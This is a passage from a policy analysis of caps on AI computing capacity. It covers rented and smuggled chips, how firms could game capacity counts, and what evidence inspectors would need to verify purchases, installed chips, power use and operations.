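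The switch to renting is well established, but the evidence only partly supports the claim that it produced the Malaysian boom. The November 2026 rule offers a rough test. If Chinese demand was behind the building, projects with Chinese tenants should stall while the others continue. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might not go ahead. A property consultant said that investors had become choosier about projects dependent on Chinese customers. These are early impressions, and one of the sources is anonymous. The rule also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia and several other countries, whoever the tenant is, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. A cancellation may therefore be weak evidence that a project depended on Chinese demand.

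The natural remedy is to count access instead of purchases, as BIS now does for data centres abroad. Customers may respond by moving again. The Carnegie researchers thought Chinese companies were probably also renting in the United States, where the November rule doesn't apply, though there was much less information about this. They suspected these companies preferred other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

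### How firms could respond to a cap on deliverable capacity

A cap on deliverable capacity would count rented chips, so buyers could not avoid the limit by renting. It has no per-chip threshold, so chips could not escape it by falling below one. Related companies could still divide their holdings to stay under the cap, so the regulator would need the same ownership tests as before. The cap would also create new ways to avoid the limit, because holders have some control over when their chips can run.

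Suppose a regulator counts running chips every 31 December, with a cap of 80,000. Firm A can run 105,000. It switches off 38,300 of them for two days, reports 66,700 and switches them on again. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, the idle time costs about $4.6 million. The 25,000 chips above the cap earn about $545 million over the rest of the year. A firm with a new power connection could also stay under the cap on the day of the count by delaying the connection until January.

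Some European banks have done something similar. Their regulators measured their borrowing at the end of each quarter, and the banks cut back certain short-term lending just before that date and resumed it afterwards. American banks had less reason to do this because their rule used a daily average. A daily average would give Firm A a count of about 104,800.

Because the capacity formula takes the smallest of several inputs, a firm can lower its count by holding back the cheapest one. Firm A was due to have power for 120,000 chips within 12 months. If it postpones its cooling upgrade, its count stays at 75,000, even though its chips, power, network and contracts would support 110,000. If the cooling takes six weeks to install, the firm can exceed the cap six weeks after deciding to. The regulator should treat an input as a limit only if the firm couldn't increase it within the period, which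 means judging what the firm could do as well as what it plans to do.

Firms might also understate their available power, although the published figures seem to overstate it. The former project manager told Mustaffa that operators reserve more electricity than they may use, to secure the price, because the likely profit can exceed the penalty for not using it. Malaysia's trade minister put the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 MW. At 2 kW a chip, that would power 11.75 million AI chips, more than half of all those in Epoch AI's worldwide data. Malaysia obviously has fewer than that, since many of its data centres do other work and maximum demand is not current use.

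A cap based on reserved power would make operators reserve less, which might make the figure more accurate for a while but would give utilities less warning of future demand. Comparing two records is safer than relying on one. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both their GPU imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A site that imports 50,000 chips but reports only enough power for 10,000 would at least have to explain the difference.

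### What a poor proxy costs those who comply

A bad measure can hurt firms that never try to avoid a cap, for example by restricting holders who pose little of the risk. Patel and colleagues pointed out that a single cloud company building a cluster of 13,000 GB300s could use up a country's entire allocation under the Diffusion Rule. A hospital network that needed more than the small-order allowance could then have been refused chips, even if it had no plans to train a frontier model.

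Ownership tests can have the same effect. Patel and colleagues noted that Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it. The November 2026 rule applies a similar test to chip designers, based on where they are headquartered. Holland & Knight warns that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify for one of the rule's two trusted categories, and will face immediate disruption unless they are already in the other.

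The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), made a broader complaint about the Diffusion Rule. It called the rule poorly calibrated and rejected BIS's claim that it would affect only the starkest risks. SIA's members wanted to sell more chips, so its opinion deserves less weight. Still, the country allocations did count a hospital's H100 the same as an AI laboratory's.

A cap that measures a poor proxy for computing can also benefit whoever controls the input it leaves out. Suppose a firm needs 120,000 chips but the cap lets it buy only 80,000, so it rents the other 40,000. If the extra demand lets cloud companies raise their price by $0.50 per chip per hour, the firm pays them about $175 million more a year, and it still uses as much computing as it would have without the cap.

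Patel and colleagues expected a similar effect from the Diffusion Rule. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could expand abroad as long as most of their computing stayed in the United States and allied countries, while local cloud companies faced fixed limits. Oracle was likely to lose out because it planned to put a larger share of its capacity in places such as Malaysia. The November 2026 rule also favours American companies, which can avoid the new licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours if the exporter reports the shipments.

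There may be a good reason for this advantage. Weijers and colleagues argue that American operators give the US government a way to govern AI abroad, because US law applies to them. If so, the government gets some control in return for the advantage, but a Malaysian operator with equally good safeguards is still at a disadvantage.

Countering all these responses makes the rules longer, which creates problems too. One company told BIS that the 2022 controls were so complex that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them. Smaller firms might then refuse lawful sales out of caution. BIS disagreed about the complexity, but by November 2026 National Law Review was describing a rule that came with a 132-page manual.

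With a simple number, a firm can work out in minutes whether a purchase is legal, and a lender can judge whether a data centre will be able to fill its racks. These are good reasons to tolerate a fairly crude measure, as long as a party can't lower its count much without giving up computing. The 2022 limit on link speed did not meet this condition, and the 2023 limits on arithmetic met it for training but not for running models.

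A regulator can keep the published limit short by holding a discretionary power in reserve. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule lets BIS require a licence for a particular shipment by telling the company that the shipment presents an unacceptable risk. The government used a similar power in April 2025 against the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet a published limit. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Frequent use would give manufacturers little reason to trust published limits, so the power is best kept for products that clearly defeat a rule's purpose.

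## What each measure requires inspectors to check

To enforce a cap, a regulator needs evidence beyond what the capped party reports. The evidence needed, and who holds it, depends on the measure. The error sizes in the table are rough judgements.

| Measure | Main evidence | Who holds it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Invoices, export filings, customs entries | Sellers and customs agencies | A few per cent for world sales, but up to a factor of two or more for a country that smuggles |
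| Installed chips | Serial numbers, site visits, satellite images | Chip makers, data-centre owners, satellite companies | Small if inspectors can enter, large if they can't |
| Deliverable capacity | All of the above, plus grid connections, cooling plans and leases | Utilities, landlords and the holder | About 25 per cent for this month, more for next year |
| Use | Bills, job logs, power meters | Cloud companies and their customers | Small for chip-hours, 30 per cent or more for operations |

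Sellers, customs agencies and cloud companies already keep most of these records for their own reasons. Researchers use satellite images, and Nvidia inspects some sites. An international chip registry, routine location checks and power metering to enforce a cap are still proposals.

### Sales, customs and laboratory records

The worldwide sales count is the most accurate of these figures, but it can still be wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) disclosed in April that its ownership data had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. A regulator with Nvidia's invoices should get a more accurate count.

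Customs records are much weaker evidence. World Trade Atlas, a trade-statistics site, warns that the product codes can't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but differences in how countries record trade can explain part of it. Importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporting countries record where they are heading, so a Malaysian server that passes through a third country can produce the same mismatch.

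The American non-profit C4ADS looked instead for entries that named restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that it believes went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Their value is less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS (2026) says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

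The laboratory check in the January 2026 rule adds physical evidence. Before each shipment leaves the United States, the laboratory must certify that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the licence application states. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. The laboratory chooses its own sample of chips to test, and BIS sets no minimum sample size.

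Suppose 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 are faster than declared. A random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 37 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5 per cent. But a manufacturer seems unlikely to mix in a few faster chips, because it would gain more by understating the speed of a whole model, which a handful of tests would expose. Sampling should therefore show how fast the chips are, but it can't show where they go afterwards or who uses them. For that, BIS depends on the buyer, who must describe its security and supply a list of remote users.

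### Smuggled chips as a test of shipment records

When someone smuggles a chip, the seller's books usually show an ordinary sale. Shipment records still give the right world total, but they assign the chip to the wrong country. Estimates of smuggling therefore give an idea of how wrong those records can be about one holder.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates:

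- The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege diversions of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts these for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never reached China, then scales the result up for undetected cases. The median is 530,000.
- The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese grey-market sellers by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The median is 700,000.

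Much of the uncertainty about how many chips have been smuggled comes from the detection rate. If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversions reached China and investigators detect 25 per cent of smuggling, the total smuggled is 600,000. If they detect 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect 80 per cent, it is under 190,000. Epoch AI treats all these rates as plausible, though a footnote puts the top of the range at 60 per cent. It bases its median of about 25 per cent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

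Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. A regulator who counted only those would miss 19 per cent of the chips in China if smuggling were at the low end of the estimated range, 35 per cent at the median and 57 per cent at the high end.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts rented chips. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and the uncertainty differs greatly between sources.

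| Source of China's computing | Median, H100-equivalents | Range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million | 7.0 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3.0 |

Company accounts cover the legal imports and much of the domestic production. For the rest, analysts must rely on leaks, court files and tender documents. One indictment, over servers made by the American company Supermicro, led ChinaTalk to raise its median estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The rental estimate is no more certain. It makes up 37 per cent of this total, whereas ChinaTalk's figure for November 2026 was about a fifth. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share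 of their computing served Chinese firms.

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher estimate, putting the restricted Nvidia hardware that had reached China at more than 1.5 GW, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. SemiAnalysis gave no chip count. Tom's Hardware divided by the chips' rated power and got 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s, which would be 2.1 million to 3.4 million H100-equivalents. If the 1.5 GW includes servers and cooling, at 1.5 kW for each H200 or 2 kW for each B200, the range falls to between 1 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Only the lower range is broadly compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, although the SemiAnalysis figure may also include chips smuggled during 2026.

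Nvidia calls smuggling a drop in the bucket and says recent court cases involve less than half of one per cent of controlled products. That figure is compatible with Epoch AI's median estimate of about 3 per cent of the world's stock if most smuggling never reaches court. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in a low number. The case for a large error in shipment records is strong, but nobody has a reliable figure for its size.

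### Finding installed chips

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale or move. Scher and colleagues propose something close to this in their draft treaty, which would track new chips from the factory and have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find the existing ones. Production is concentrated enough to make the first entry for each new chip reliable, but unreported moves would introduce errors later.

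The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how inspectors could use a registry. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If 50,000 chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see ten machines chosen at random from the import list would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since chips can be in storage or transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under US export law extremely seriously. The United States put it on a trade blacklist on 24 November 2026.

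Site visits can fail when the owner has time to prepare. US prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Supermicro case showed auditors substitute servers with labels transferred from the real ones. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee describes the same trick with copied serial numbers. Unannounced visits would help, as would a secret key built into each chip. The chip could use its key to sign a new message from the inspector, and a substitute with a copied label couldn't.

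Location verification would replace some visits with remote checks. One method is to time a chip's reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was in or near Malaysia and not in China. But a switched-off chip can't reply, so this method couldn't distinguish a chip stored in a warehouse from one that had disappeared.

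Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on a tool to locate its chips but had not released it by October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That month, the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 restricted B300s on China Telecom's network through monitoring software that outsiders could reach, but the firm couldn't tell where the chips physically were.

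Inspectors without access to a site can use satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI measures the cooling equipment visible in the images, estimates how much power it could serve, and estimates the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one Nebraska site has 237 MW for computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per MW. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per MW, as newer chips arrive. An analyst who got the power right but assumed the wrong generation of chips could still misjudge the site's computing capacity by a factor of 2.7.

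Analysts using satellite images also find only the sites they think to look for. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on Chinese computing clusters as lower-bound estimates, because coverage is limited and China publishes little. Known sites are easier to assess. Epoch AI has estimated that the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

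### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, which would let officials compare the two. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of GPUs they were importing, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He later limited the requirement to GPUs under US export controls, The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reported. The plan isn't yet law, and the government expects to put a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.

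It would fill a large gap. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysia has required permits for US-origin AI chips leaving the country since July 2025, but that importers need no licence and data centres don't have to name their end users. Johari's ministry said in November that it still had no details from operators about their Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable, because most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

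Suppose a site declares 40,000 B200s and its meter averages 50 MW. At 2 kW a chip, that is enough power for 25,000 busy chips. The other 15,000 may have gone to China, or may be in boxes or waiting for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that chips vary in rated power, from 700 watts for an H200 to 1,000 for a B200, and that other equipment uses electricity too. It concludes that reliable checks would need physical audits or a way to track individual chips. Johari hasn't said whether the law would require serial numbers or inspections.

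Excluding uncontrolled GPUs weakens the comparison further. The meter measures the whole site's power use, so 30 MW of undeclared equipment could hide the fact that 15,000 declared chips are missing. Malaysia could fix this by asking for a full equipment list and not publishing any of it.

### Estimating deliverable capacity

Much of the evidence on deliverable capacity comes from third parties. Utilities know when a grid connection is due, builders know when the cooling will be ready, and landlords and customers hold the leases.

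Estimates vary widely when the regulator has to predict which data centres will open. Industry sources put Malaysia's data-centre capacity at about 1.4 GW. The investment bank Kenanga counts a pipeline of 12.3 GW with a secured electricity supply, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. Only 55 of the 117 approved centres are operating. Capacity within 12 months must be between 1.4 and 12.3 GW, and a regulator would have to examine the unfinished sites one by one to narrow that range.

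Because the formula sets capacity by the scarcest input, an inspector who enters the best guess for each input will tend to overstate what the holder can run. Firm A's capacity within a year was 105,000 chips, limited by cooling. If its cooling turns out 15 per cent worse than planned, capacity falls to about 89,000, but if it turns out 15 per cent better, capacity rises only to 110,000, because the firm's contracts then become the limit. Inspectors should allow for this bias before finding anyone in breach.

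### Estimating use from electricity

Cloud companies already count chip-hours to bill their customers, so a count of time used needs little new evidence. Counting operations is harder. The fullest proposal comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July of that year that had not yet had formal peer review. Inspectors would meter the chips' power draw and multiply it by their efficiency:

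Operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P(t) is the power draw in watts at time t, and E(t) is the number of operations the chips perform per joule of energy. (The paper labels E as operations per watt, but a watt is one joule per second, so the units work only with joules.)

Suppose 10,000 H100s draw 6.6 MW for 20 days and 4.8 MW for the next 10. They use 4,320 megawatt-hours, or 1.56 × 10¹³ joules. If the chips perform 6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, the total is 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how the total changes if the efficiency is 30 per cent lower or higher.

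| Operations per joule | Estimated total | Against a limit of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | Under |
| 6.0 × 10¹¹ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | Under |
| 7.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.21 × 10²⁵ | Over |

The total changes by the same 30 per cent, so even with a perfect meter the inspector could not tell whether the developer had broken the rule. To be sure of catching a violation, the inspector would have to investigate any estimate above 7.7 × 10²⁴.

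Baker and colleagues say there is no simple way to work out a chip's computing rate from power measurements. Utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, and the energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, how much data the chip moves, its clock speed and its temperature. They think the error could be small for a known type of work, but the power record may fit several types. Inspectors might learn only that the chips performed one number of operations if they were training models and another if they were running them. They would then need the developer to produce the results of one or the other.

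During training, chips often recalculate a result because fetching it from memory would take longer, so they perform more operations than the model requires. A rule has to state whether these repeated operations count.

A few standard power meters can cover a whole data centre, but inspectors must then subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Metering every chip makes this subtraction unnecessary but might require changes to thousands of servers. Either way, inspectors have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

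Baker and colleagues also describe a method that avoids the efficiency figure. Inspectors count the hours the chips were active and compare them with the hours the declared work should have taken. The 10,000 H100s were active for 7.2 million chip-hours in those 30 days. If the developer declares and proves work of 8 × 10²⁴ operations, that should take about 5.6 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of full speed. The other 1.6 million could have gone to a secret training run of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or the developer could be honest and have run its chips at 31 per cent of full speed. Because of this uncertainty, the paper recommends making realistic assumptions about speed, helping developers who fall short of them, and checking whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work.

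Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around both the external sensors and the security features inside chips until much more research is done. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could start sooner because they need no new technology, but they could fail if staff are loyal and each person knows only part of the work.

### A countable trigger and a closer cap

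Accountants working from the same invoices will agree on how many chips a company bought, but engineers may disagree about its deliverable capacity, and a company facing a cap can hire its own engineers. If Firm A claims that its cooling limits it to 75,000 chips and the regulator replies that Firm A could install more cooling within six weeks, a court may have to decide.

Disputes over the estimate matter only near the cap. If the cap is 80,000 chips and the estimate could be 25 per cent too high or too low, the regulator can be confident which side of the cap a holder is on when its true capacity is below about 64,000 or above about 107,000. The purchase count is exact, but it can be much further from a holder's true capacity. In the original example, it overstated what Firm A could run this month by half and missed half of what Firm B could use. For these firms, the estimate is clearly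 the better measure, even though it can be disputed. Estimating the capacity of a thousand small holders with no prospect of reaching the cap would waste inspectors' time.

A regulator can use both chip counts and deliverable capacity. It would use sales and lease records to identify holders with more than a set number of chips. Only those holders would have to report their power, cooling and contracts and admit inspectors, and the cap would apply to their deliverable capacity. Suppose the threshold is 40,000 chips, and 20 of the 500 companies that hold AI chips own or lease more than that. Inspectors would study those 20, and the regulator would check only sales and lease records for the other 480.

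The trigger must be low enough to allow for chips missing from the records. If the records missed the same share of chips as they would for China at the top of Epoch AI's smuggling range, a holder would have 2.3 times its recorded chips, and a cap of 80,000 would need a trigger of about 34,000. The trigger could be higher for domestic companies with audited accounts if it counted rented chips. A trigger of 70,000 based on purchases alone would miss Firm B.

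The regulator can also reduce disputes by deciding in advance who must prove what. It could set standard conversions, such as 1.5 kW for each H100, and count all of a holder's owned and leased chips as deliverable until the holder proves otherwise. The holder would submit its own estimate and the supporting data, as exchanges do when they estimate deliverable supply for the CFTC. Firm A would then have good reason to show inspectors its meters and building plans, because its count would be 100,000 until it did. A company that preferred secrecy could accept the higher count and sell some chips.

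This arrangement depends on a regulator that can demand documents and enter buildings, which the United States can't do in China. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose requires continuous physical access for inspectors. Without such a treaty, a government that caps a rival country's compute or chips has to rely on sales records, satellite images and intelligence, and it should take the smuggling estimates into account when setting the cap.
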